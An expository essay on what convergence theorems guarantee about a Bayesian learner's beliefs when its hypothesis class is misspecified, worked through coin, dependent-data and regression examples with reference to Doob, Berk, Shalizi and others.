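# What can be guaranteed about a learning agent's long-run beliefs when all its hypotheses are wrong

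## What a convergence guarantee says about a learner

A Bayesian learner keeps a list of possible descriptions of how its data arise, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as data come in. The learner may be a person, a statistical procedure or a piece of software. Since the 1940s, statisticians and later economists have proved theorems, called convergence guarantees, about where such a learner's beliefs end up after a very long run of data. An outsider can use them to predict the learner's eventual beliefs without following every revision. Most of these theorems assume that one description on the list is exactly right.

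Few real learners meet that assumption. An agent that is part of a larger world cannot hold a complete description of it. Milder cases are common in economics. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) trace wrong models both to biases such as overconfidence and to deliberate simplification of an environment too complex to represent.

The learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of descriptions to which it gives any probability. (With a continuum of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, a single hypothesis can have zero probability and still be in the class, as long as every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.) The *prior* is the learner's set of probabilities before it sees the data, and the *posterior* is its set of probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior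 probability by its *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. An *observer*, unlike the learner, knows the process that generates the data. The hypothesis class is *correctly specified*, or *realizable*, if it contains that process, and *misspecified* if it doesn't.

### A fair coin and two hypotheses

A learner watching flips of a fair coin considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.6, and gives each a prior probability of one half. It therefore assigns probability 0.55 to heads on the first flip. Heads would lower its probability that the coin is fair to 5/11 (about 0.455), and tails would raise it to 5/9 (about 0.556). The average of these, weighted by the learner's own probabilities for heads and tails, is 0.55 × 5/11 + 0.45 × 5/9 = 0.5. So the learner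 expects zero change in its belief on average, although either outcome would change that belief.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A Bayesian learner's probabilities are always martingales when the expectation is calculated from its own beliefs, because a learner that expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its confidence should have raised it today. *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning*, a lecture from the computational economics project QuantEcon, simulates this 10,000 times with data drawn from the learner's own predictions. When one of two hypotheses had a prior probability of 0.3, the learner became certain of it in 29.86% of runs and certain of the other in the rest. Such a learner can foresee that it will become certain of one of the hypotheses, and its chance of becoming certain of a given one equals that hypothesis's prior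 probability.

The observer knows that heads comes up half the time and so, unlike the learner, weights the two outcomes equally. For the observer, the learner's expected belief in the fair coin is 0.5 × 0.455 + 0.5 × 0.556, or about 0.505, so that belief tends to rise.

The drift is easier to see in the log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "fair" divided by the probability of "0.6". Each tails adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 and each heads subtracts ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182. With a fair coin the average gain is half the difference, 0.0204 nats a flip (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). This number is the *KL divergence* of the 0.6 hypothesis from the truth, after Kullback and Leibler:

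KL(truth ‖ hypothesis) = the average, under the truth, of ln(true probability of the outcome ÷ the hypothesis's probability of it).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes* shows in general form that, by the law of large numbers, the log likelihood ratio divided by the number of observations converges to this divergence. Here the divergence is 0.0204 nats per flip. Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to 6.91 nats, so a learner that starts at even odds needs about 6.91/0.0204, or 340, flips on average to reach them. Single flips remain unpredictable. Each one moves the log odds by about 0.2, ten times the average change per flip, and after 340 flips roughly three runs in a hundred still favour the wrong hypothesis.

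The learner is right to expect no change, and the observer is right to expect a steady rise. If the probability of heads were 0.6, the log odds of "fair" would fall by 0.0201 nats a flip. The learner doesn't know which coin it has, so it averages over the rise and the fall. Hansen and Sargent, in *Likelihood Ratio and Score Processes*, derive the same pattern for a much wider family of processes, where the log likelihood ratio drifts one way under one model's probabilities and the opposite way under the other's.

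KL divergence also measures the average extra log loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. When a coin is fair, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.6 has an average log loss 0.0204 nats per flip higher than one that always gives 0.5, so its expected total excess grows without limit. The two-hypothesis learner's total excess loss never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the sequence, because the learner gives any sequence of flips at least half the probability that the fair hypothesis gives it. In general, the bound is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

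### Three theorems, and whose probability they use

The classical guarantees hold "almost surely", which means with probability one. A reader needs to know whose probability.

Joseph Doob proved the oldest of these guarantees in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the conditions in full. The theorem requires that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that different hypotheses imply different distributions (*identifiability*), and that a technical condition for averaging over the hypotheses holds. Under these conditions, there is a set of hypotheses with total prior probability one such that, whenever a member of the set generates the data, the posterior *concentrates* on that member, meaning that the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it tends to one.

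The proof starts from the fact that the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it converges. Its limit is the probability the learner would hold after seeing the entire infinite sequence. That sequence determines the long-run frequency of every event, the frequencies determine the distribution, and, because the hypotheses are identifiable, the distribution determines the hypothesis. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains the true hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

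The "almost surely" in Doob's theorem is a probability calculated by drawing a hypothesis from the learner's prior and then drawing data from that hypothesis, so it reflects the learner's own view of the world. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in the notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) that the Bayesian is "subjectively certain" of converging on the truth, and adds that this is less reassuring than one might wish. The guarantee is enough for the coin with two hypotheses, since each has positive prior probability and neither can fall into the exceptional set. With a continuum of hypotheses, the exceptional set can matter, and the theorem does not identify its members. Freedman argued in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that Doob's result is completely satisfactory if nature really picks the parameter by a known random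 mechanism, but not if the parameter is fixed and the prior is chosen for convenience. Miller's defence is that a well-chosen prior on finitely many parameters leaves an exceptional set of zero volume. That seems fair for small models, though it still doesn't establish whether the learner converges for any particular parameter value.

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem uses the observer's probability instead. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) gives its two conditions, again for independent draws from a distribution inside the class. The first is that, for every δ above zero, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses within a KL divergence of δ nats from the truth. The second is that statistical tests exist that distinguish the truth from everything outside a chosen neighbourhood, with error rates that shrink to zero uniformly as data accumulate.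 The posterior then concentrates in that neighbourhood almost surely under the true distribution. An observer can use this result directly because it holds for the process that actually generates the data.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions in 1962. Let P be a learner's probability over infinite sequences and Q another such probability. Suppose Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that Q gives probability zero to every event that P does. Then, almost surely under Q, the two forecasts of the entire future given the same past *merge*, which means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event tends to zero. If Q belongs to a second learner, the theorem shows only that the second learner is certain the forecasts will merge. If Q is the true process, they will merge with true probability one, but absolute continuity is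 then an assumption about the world. It holds whenever the learner gives the true process positive prior probability (a "grain of truth").

Absolute continuity is easy to violate. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* considers two learners with smooth priors over every possible bias of a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.65. Both learners' forecasts for the next flip approach 0.65. But both assign probability zero to the share of heads tending to exactly 0.65, which has true probability one, so neither ever merges with the truth in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. The learners still approach each other, because both posteriors come to resemble the same bell curve around the observed frequency. In QuantEcon's run, the gap between their forecasts of the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially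 necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

### When the truth lies outside the class

Suppose the learner with hypotheses 0.5 and 0.6 instead observes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The learner is certain that the share of heads will tend to 0.5 or 0.6, but with probability one it will tend to 0.7. The learner gives the set of all sequences with that limit probability zero, so Doob's theorem guarantees nothing about its beliefs on them.

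Esponda and Pouzo identify the step where the martingale argument fails. An event that has probability one under the learner's prior-weighted mixture also has probability one under almost every hypothesis in the class, but it need not have probability one under a true process outside the class. They had already given this reason in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016) for abandoning martingale arguments in their theory of agents with wrong models.

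The learner gets no warning from any of this. Its beliefs are still a martingale under its own prior, and if it applied Doob's theorem, it would validly conclude from its own premises that it was certain to find the truth. Before the data arrive, a misspecified learner is as sure of success as a correctly specified one.

The other two theorems don't apply to the 0.7 coin either. The nearer hypothesis, 0.6, is 0.0216 nats from the truth, so the prior gives zero probability to any smaller KL neighbourhood of the truth, and Schwartz's condition fails. Absolute continuity fails because the learner gives probability zero to a long-run share of 0.7. Absolute continuity can still hold when a hypothesis is false. If someone tampers with the first ten flips of an otherwise fair coin, the learner's fair hypothesis is false, but it gives every result of those flips a positive probability, so merging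 still occurs. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

### When the truth is inside but the prior is thin around it

A learner's beliefs can converge to the wrong hypothesis even when the true one is in its class. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the posterior converges to the truth provided the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many outcomes, this can fail. In an example that Freedman constructed in 1963, the data are positive integers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every open neighbourhood of that distribution. As data accumulate,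 the posterior nevertheless concentrates entirely on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

Schwartz's theorem implies that this prior puts too little probability near the truth as measured by KL divergence. "Neighbourhood" in Freedman's example has a looser meaning, in which two distributions are near each other if they nearly agree on the first several integers. The prior puts enough probability near the truth in this looser sense, but distributions that are close in this way can still differ badly in the tail, which can make the KL divergence large.

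Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore built a second example from a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed for an ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from noisy measurements. For a certain three-peaked noise distribution, the Bayes estimate never settles and keeps alternating between a value above the true centre and its mirror image below, while the plain average of the data converges to the true centre. They warn that in problems with very many parameters, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

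Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. Freedman proved in 1965 that, in a topological sense, most pairs of a prior and a truth are inconsistent. Kleijn replies that the only justifiable conclusion is that a condition was missing, and that Schwartz had supplied one. Her condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn describes a model, densities on an interval of known width and unknown position, in which no prior can satisfy the condition but the posterior still converges to the truth. The condition also does not guarantee that the posterior will be close to the truth in every sense. *Hellinger distance* compares two probability densities point by point, and is stricter than the loose sense above. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) re-examines a construction by Andrew Barron in which Schwartz's prior condition holds and the posterior stays near the truth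 in the loose sense, but concentrates away from it in Hellinger distance. Barron's construction is still the only known counterexample of its kind.

### Four things a guarantee may promise

These examples come apart in different places, because "the learner converges" can mean four things.

1. Beliefs settle. The martingale property alone delivers this, by the learner's own probability, without fixing the limit. Diaconis and Freedman's estimate of a centre breaks this promise, since it swings forever.
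2. Beliefs settle in a particular place. Doob and Schwartz name the place, the truth. Freedman's geometric learner settles somewhere else.
3. The learner reaches a certain degree of confidence, at a certain speed. For the fair coin the log odds grow by 0.0204 nats a flip. Confidence of this sort measures how much better one hypothesis fits than its rivals in the class, and Bayes' rule never compares them with anything outside it, so near-certainty is compatible with being wrong.
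4. The learner predicts or acts well. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about prediction, as is the ceiling of 0.69 nats on the coin learner's excess log loss. Good prediction does not need settled knowledge of which hypothesis is true: if two hypotheses imply the same probabilities for all data, the learner's odds between them never move, and its forecasts are none the worse for it. Good action needs more than good forecasts of the data that happen to arrive. In all three theorems the data come in regardless of what the learner does. A learner whose choices affect what it sees has *action-dependent data*, and it can forecast the results of its usual choice perfectly while being badly wrong about an alternative it never tries.

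## A coin whose true bias is not among the hypotheses

In the simplest kind of misspecification, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the learner cannot influence them, and none of its hypotheses matches that distribution. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only four values for the probability of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With probability one, the learner becomes certain that the value is 0.6.

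For a fair coin, the KL divergence of the hypothesis "heads has probability θ" is −½ ln(4θ(1 − θ)). The last column of the table shows how many flips a learner with equal priors needs, on average, before it favours 0.6 over each rival by 1000 to 1.

| Hypothesis | KL divergence (nats per flip) | Gap to the best | Flips to reach 1000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.123 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 103 |
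| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.490 | 14 |

The *best-fit set* consists of the hypotheses in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here it contains only 0.6, and the next best hypothesis is 0.3. Each flip that lands heads adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.693 to the log odds of 0.6 over 0.3, and each tails subtracts ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.560. The average gain is 0.067 nats a flip, which equals the gap between the two divergences. At that rate, the log odds rise by 6.91, which multiplies the odds by 1000, in about 103 flips. Individual runs vary a lot around this average because a single flip moves the log odds by about 0.6. After 103 flips, roughly one run in six still has 0.3 ahead of 0.6.

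More flips make the learner more confident in 0.6 but bring it no closer to 0.5, so its forecasts keep incurring the extra loss of 0.020 nats per flip.

The best-fitting hypothesis need not be the one numerically closest to the true bias. If the coin landed heads 75% of the time, 0.6 and 0.9 would be equally far from the truth, but their divergences would be 0.050 and 0.092, so 0.6 would fit better. The 0.9 hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 0.1, so its likelihood falls sharply each time tails comes up.

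### Why belief goes to the best fit

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior ends up confined to a set that he called the "asymptotic carrier", which is the best-fit set. Esponda and Pouzo give a version with a rate. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains no best-fit hypothesis. Almost surely under the true process, after t observations,

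posterior probability of C ≤ L × exp(−t(ρ − error)),

where L is a constant, the error tends to zero, and ρ is the smallest KL divergence in C minus the smallest in the whole class. The "almost surely" is the observer's, as in Schwartz's theorem.

The proof starts from the law of large numbers, which makes the average log-likelihood ratio converge to the KL divergence, as it did for the two-hypothesis coin. After t observations, a hypothesis's likelihood divided by the true likelihood is roughly exp(−t × KL). With finitely many hypotheses, this nearly completes the proof, because the posterior odds between two hypotheses are their prior odds times the ratio of two such exponentials, and so increasingly favor the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence.

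A continuum of hypotheses requires two more conditions. First, the averages must converge at a common rate across the class. Otherwise, at every sample size, some badly fitting hypothesis might fit the data well by chance. Esponda and Pouzo ensure this by assuming that the parameters fill a closed and bounded region, that the likelihood varies continuously with the parameter, and that no hypothesis's likelihood differs too much from the true one. Second, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best-fit set, so that the slowly shrinking likelihoods there receive positive weight. The posterior probability of C is then at most a quantity that shrinks at the rate of C's best member, divided by one that shrinks at close to the rate of the best fit.

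The argument holds whether or not the smallest divergence is zero. If the class contains the truth, the best-fit set is the truth and the learner finds it. Esponda and Pouzo note that maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method, also converges to the best-fit set when the model is wrong, as White showed in 1982.

A common pace of convergence is much harder to guarantee in very large hypothesis classes. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior still concentrates near the best fit under conditions on the size of the class and on the prior's mass near the best fit. Without such conditions, concentration can fail.

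### Two hypotheses that fit equally badly

Berk's theorem guarantees convergence to a single hypothesis only if the best-fit set has one member. Berk's 1966 paper includes an example in which the posterior doesn't converge. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming a correct model.

Esponda and Pouzo present the example with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.25 or 0.75. Both have a KL divergence of 0.144 from the fair coin. Heads is three times as probable under 0.75 as under 0.25, and the reverse holds for tails. If the prior odds are even, the log odds of 0.75 therefore equal the number of heads minus the number of tails, multiplied by ln 3. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by ln 3 = 1.10 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk without drift.

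Such a walk wanders far from zero. After 100 flips, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10, and a lead of 10 corresponds to odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The odds for the leading hypothesis are at least that large in 37% of runs, and their median is 729 to 1. After 10,000 flips, they exceed 1000 to 1 in about 94% of runs. This confidence is unwarranted, because the two hypotheses fit the coin equally badly.

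The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, with probability one. The posterior probability that the bias is 0.75 comes arbitrarily close to one, then arbitrarily close to zero, and keeps alternating forever, whatever the learner's prior.

The learner greatly underestimates its chance of changing its mind. Suppose it has reached odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of 0.75. Its beliefs are a martingale under its own probabilities, so it assigns a probability of about 1 in 30,000 to ever returning to even odds. In fact, it will return eventually with probability one, and it has about a one in three chance of doing so within the next 100 flips. An observer can therefore predict that the learner will nearly always be confident and will change its mind repeatedly, but not which hypothesis it will favour at a distant date.

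Ties among three or more hypotheses are harder to analyse. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (Mildner, 2026) describes the posterior's behaviour inside such a best-fit set as a significant open problem when the prior gives no single hypothesis positive probability.

### Data that depend on their own past

Berk's argument uses independence to make the average log-likelihood ratio converge, but it also converges for many processes with memory. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, set out to extend the theorem to them. The paper replaces the divergence per observation with a *divergence rate*, which is the limit, as n grows, of 1/n times the KL divergence between the true distribution of the first n observations and the hypothesis's. The main assumption is that, for every hypothesis,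 the average log-likelihood ratio converges to minus this rate.

One of Shalizi's examples is a process that produces ones in blocks of even length, separated by zeros in blocks of any length. Predicting the next symbol requires knowing whether the current block of ones has had odd or even length so far, which can depend on data from arbitrarily long ago. The hypotheses are all the processes in which the next symbol depends on some fixed number of previous symbols. All of them are wrong, but longer memories allow better approximations, with divergence rates arbitrarily close to zero. No hypothesis reaches zero, so the best-fit set is empty. Concentration then has to mean that the posterior moves to hypotheses with divergence rates ever closer to zero, and so with ever longer memories.

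Even if convergence holds for each hypothesis separately, the posterior can remain concentrated on hypotheses that fit very badly in the long run. A large class can contain a memoriser for every finite string of data, meaning a hypothesis under which that string repeats forever. Whatever the data so far, some memoriser gives them probability one. That memoriser is ruled out when the data fail to repeat, but by then a longer one fits perfectly. If the prior gives memorisers enough weight, they dominate the posterior at every stage.

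Shalizi's remedy is a sequence of growing sets of hypotheses. The log-likelihood ratios must converge uniformly within these sets. The prior probability outside them must shrink exponentially, at more than twice the lowest divergence rate in the class. The sets must also grow slowly enough that averages over each set have nearly converged by the time the proof uses that set. These conditions tie the prior to the true process, and Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence when the model is wrong.

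Later authors have relied widely on these results, and Esponda and Pouzo's survey of January 2026 cites them as the extension of Berk's theorem to dependent data. But in November 2026, Mildner showed that the proofs of five of Shalizi's six theorems are incorrect, including the proof that the posterior concentrates. Shalizi assumed a timing condition for the growing sets, but that proof applies it to their overlaps with other sets, where it might not hold.

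Mildner's counterexample to the sixth theorem, which concerns the speed of concentration, uses only a fair coin. The learner considers every bias between 1/4 and 3/4, and its prior density is proportional to exp(−|θ − ½|⁻ᵐ) for some m above 2, so the density falls toward zero extremely fast near the truth. All of Shalizi's assumptions hold. According to the theorem, the posterior should concentrate on hypotheses within t^(−2/m) nats of the truth after t flips, but the posterior probability of that set tends to zero. With m = 4 and 10,000 flips, the set contains biases between about 0.43 and 0.57, while the posterior still peaks near 0.29 or 0.71. The learner does eventually converge to 0.5, but far more slowly than the theorem states.

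Mildner also gives conditions under which concentration does hold for dependent data and wrong models. The central one deals with memorisers. If a hypothesis has fitted t observations better than its long-run rate warrants by u nats per observation, its likelihood is too large by a factor of e^(tu). The total prior probability of such hypotheses must therefore shrink faster than e^(−tu). The prior probability outside the growing sets need only shrink faster than the best divergence rate, whereas Shalizi required twice that rate. Anyone predicting a learner's beliefs about a process with memory should check these conditions instead of the 2009 ones.

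### A bound on prediction that holds for every sequence

A guarantee about forecasts requires none of this. The learner's forecast for each observation is an average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current posterior probabilities. Multiply together the probabilities that it gave to each observation as it arrived, and the product is the probability that the prior-weighted mixture gives to the entire sequence:

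mixture probability = Σ (prior weight of hypothesis × probability of the sequence under that hypothesis).

Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives, for every hypothesis in the class,

total log loss of the learner ≤ total log loss of the hypothesis + ln(1 / its prior weight).

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) presents this as the whole proof. The earlier bound, for a coin learner whose hypotheses include the true bias, is a special case. No step uses a true process, so the data may be dependent or even chosen by an adversary. A learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of a stated comparison. A Bayesian's regret against the better of two equally weighted hypotheses is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on any sequence of any length.

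The learner with the tied hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 therefore predicts almost as well as the better of the two, although its beliefs never settle. Suppose that 100 flips give 55 heads. The 0.75 hypothesis has a total log loss of 78.21 nats, the 0.25 hypothesis 89.19, and the learner 78.90. The learner's swings of confidence do little harm because, with equal priors, the odds are even exactly when the two hypotheses have the same total loss. When the odds cross that point, the hypothesis the learner had favoured has therefore done no worse overall than the other.

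The bound does not measure how good the best hypothesis is. Over the same 100 flips, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have lost only 69.31 nats, and the learner falls further behind that forecast by roughly 0.14 nats per flip. Yet the learner itself forecasts 0.5 whenever it gives its two hypotheses equal weight, since 0.5 is the average of 0.25 and 0.75. Bayes' rule brings the weights back to equality infinitely often, but the next flip always makes them unequal again.

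*Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) makes the general point that Bayes' rule competes with the best single hypothesis but not with the best fixed mixture of hypotheses. From a Bayesian point of view there is no reason it should, because such mixtures are outside the hypothesis class.

### Updating more slowly than Bayes' rule

A learner can reach those mixtures by moving only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

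new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update of the old belief.

Psychologists introduced this rule in the 1960s to describe people who underreact to evidence. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies what it does when every hypothesis is wrong. The paper assumes independent data, finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, and weights γ that decline over time. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the learner keeps revising its beliefs, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise fades. Setting γ to 1/n at the nth observation satisfies both conditions. The learner's forecast then converges almost surely to the mixture of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

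Suppose the learner in the tied-coin example gives the hypothesis 0.75 a probability of 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, heads would raise that probability to 0.964 and tails would lower it to 0.75. A fair coin makes these equally likely, so the average is 0.857, which is closer to one half. A Bayesian makes the full jump every time, and the jumps are large enough to outweigh this average pull towards one half. With a small γ, the learner makes only a small fraction of each jump. Many of these smaller jumps average out, so the pull brings the learner to even odds and a forecast of 0.5.

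The learner with the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would also come to forecast 0.5 instead of 0.6. Many mixtures of the four give that forecast, and the theorem does not determine which one the learner's beliefs approach. If its only hypotheses were 0.6 and 0.9, slower updating would not help, since every mixture gives heads a probability of at least 0.6.

Bervoets and colleagues show that if γ stays constant instead of declining, belief can keep oscillating around the best mixture, though it spends more of its time near that mixture the closer γ is to zero. It also matters that γ doesn't depend on what the learner sees. In one of their examples, the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, the hypotheses are 0.75 and 0.25, and the learner reacts three times as strongly to flips that support the hypothesis it currently favours. Its belief in 0.75 then has two stable values, 1 and 0.3,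 whereas a slow learner that reacted equally to all flips would reach 5/6.

Orseau and colleagues arrived at the same rule from machine learning, and they give a bound for it that holds on every sequence. With N hypotheses, T observations and a suitable constant γ, the regret against the best fixed mixture is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N. For two hypotheses and 10,000 flips that is about 236 nats, whereas the Bayesian with the tied coin typically ends up about 1,400 nats behind a constant forecast of 0.5. However, the rule weakens the guarantee against the best single hypothesis, raising the regret bound from ln 2 to (ln 2)/γ. The γ that gives the bound of 236 is about 0.006, which raises this second bound from 0.69 nats to about 118.

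Some updating is still necessary. A learner that kept even weights forever would forecast the fair coin perfectly, but only because even weights happen to be right for that coin. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) gives a bound on the regret of a learner that never changes its weights, measured against the best fixed weights, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of observations.

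A learner can make better forecasts without having better beliefs about what produces the data. Bervoets and colleagues consider a learner trying to identify which of two states the world is in from signals that are "high" two thirds of the time in the actual state. The learner wrongly thinks that signals are high 90% of the time in that state and 10% of the time in the other. A Bayesian with this model becomes certain of the right state, while a slow updater settles on giving it a probability of 17/24, because weighting the two hypotheses that way predicts the observed frequency of high signals. If the learner's model instead swaps the 90% and 10% between the states, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slow updater still gives the right one a probability of 7/24. Slow updating is therefore the better choice here only if the learner's model would lead a Bayesian to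 the wrong state, and the learner cannot tell whether it would.

If no hypothesis in the class makes the same forecasts as some mixture of the others, and one of the hypotheses is true, a slow updater's beliefs converge to certainty in the true one. A slow updater that stays undecided over such a class therefore has some evidence of misspecification, which a Bayesian's posterior would not have given it. Bervoets and colleagues suggest building a statistical test on this but leave its calibration to future work.

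Not every form of underreaction produces these results. A *tempered posterior* also discounts the evidence, by raising the likelihood to a power below one. On the tied coin, a power of one half halves each step of the log odds from ln 3, but they still follow a random walk that never settles. Bervoets and colleagues and Mildner both show that when a single hypothesis fits best, tempering leads to the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule. Tempering scales down the log odds by a constant factor, so they still grow without limit, whereas the slow updater caps how far any one observation can move the probabilities themselves.

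## A regression that is wrong about its noise

A learner estimates a mean from independent measurements whose standard deviation is 2. Its hypotheses cover every possible value of the mean, but they all assume a standard deviation of 1, so every one of them is wrong. The best-fitting hypothesis still has the right mean, and the posterior concentrates on it, as we would expect from Berk's theorem.

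The posterior is too narrow, though. After 100 measurements, a learner with a flat prior has a normal posterior centred on the sample average, with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. Its 95% *credible interval*, the central range to which it gives 95% probability, therefore extends 0.196 to either side of the average. But the average itself varies between sets of 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the interval contains the true mean in only 67% of sets. More data doesn't raise this percentage, because the width of the interval and the typical error of the average both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If the true standard deviation of the noise were 10, the interval would contain the true mean 16% of the time.

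Kleijn and van der Vaart proved the general result behind this in 2012. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, summarise it. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve with its centre at the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the parameter value that makes the data most probable. This happens whether or not the class contains the truth. The curve's covariance matrix, which describes its width in every direction, is V⁻¹/n. Across data sets, however, the estimate itself varies with covariance

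V⁻¹ Λ V⁻¹ / n.

V is the average curvature of the log loss at the best fit, and Λ is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. Statisticians call the second formula the "sandwich" because Λ is between two copies of V⁻¹. If the class contains the truth, V and Λ are equal and the two formulas agree. In the example, V is 1 and Λ is 4, so the learner uses a variance of 1/n when the real variance is 4/n.

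Wu and Martin conclude that coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. An observer can still predict the centre of the learner's beliefs, and estimate V and Λ from the data to find how wide those beliefs should be. The corrected interval covers the best-fit parameter, which is useful here only because that parameter is also the true mean.

### Half the points exactly on the line

In the next example, the learner gets the noise wrong in a different way, and its beliefs move toward the wrong hypotheses. *Linear regression* predicts an outcome Y as a weighted sum of other measured quantities, called *covariates*, plus noise. The standard model assumes normal noise with the same variance at every point. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data that violate only the equal-variance assumption.

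The simulation tosses a fair coin for each observation. After tails, it draws 50 covariates from a standard normal distribution and sets Y to 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/20. After heads, it sets every covariate and Y to zero. These "easy" points lie on the true line, without noise.

The learner has 51 nested models. Model p uses the first p covariates, and its hypotheses cover all possible coefficients and noise variances. The prior puts more weight on smaller models, with about 56% on the model without covariates and 3% on the model with four. A uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results. The best-fit hypothesis is in the four-covariate model and has the true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20. It also has the smallest expected squared error of all the hypotheses, and its variance equals that error.

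A learner that found this hypothesis would therefore do well. But over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many covariates. The squared error was about three times the best attainable value until roughly the 100th observation (Grünwald and van Ommen 2014, a longer first version of the paper under the same title). The learner also underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the largest model had 100 covariates instead of 50.

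In a control experiment, every point had the same noise variance, equal to the previous average. The learner then performed excellently, and raising the maximum number of covariates from 50 to 100 made essentially no difference. In another version, the covariates were powers of a single variable and the true relation was a flat line. The simplest model contained the best hypothesis, but the posterior still moved to high-degree polynomials.

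Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data "evilly". The effect is smaller but still appears when the easy points have a little noise, so it doesn't require exact zeros. It also depends somewhat on the prior. With one prior from the regression literature, the learner did quite well until the experimenters increased the share of easy points.

### How a mixture beats every hypothesis in it

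Bayes' rule weights each model by the probability its mixture of hypotheses assigned to the data. A model can therefore gain posterior probability because its mixture forecasts well, even if every hypothesis in it forecasts badly.

Each hypothesis has one noise variance for all points. The best variance, 1/40, is a compromise that is too large for the easy points and too small for the noisy ones. A model with 50 coefficients can fit the noisy points closely, or exactly if there are fewer than 50 of them, and so account for the data with a much smaller variance. Many different sets of coefficients do this. They all predict roughly zero where the covariates are zero but disagree elsewhere, so their mixture, unlike any single hypothesis in the class, is narrow at the easy points and wide at the noisy ones.

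An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how a forecast can have a better log score than the best hypothesis but a larger squared error. Suppose the forecast has a variance of 1/1000 at the easy points and 1/40 at the noisy ones, where its centre also misses the true line by 0.05 in mean square. Compared with the best hypothesis, it gains ½ ln 25 = 1.61 nats on each easy point and loses 0.05/(2 × 1/40) = 1 nat on each noisy one, for an average gain of 0.30 nats per observation. Its mean squared error is 0.05, against 0.025 for the best hypothesis. A single hypothesis with a variance of 1/1000 everywhere could not get this gain. Even with the true coefficients, it would score 10.4 nats per observation worse than the best hypothesis.

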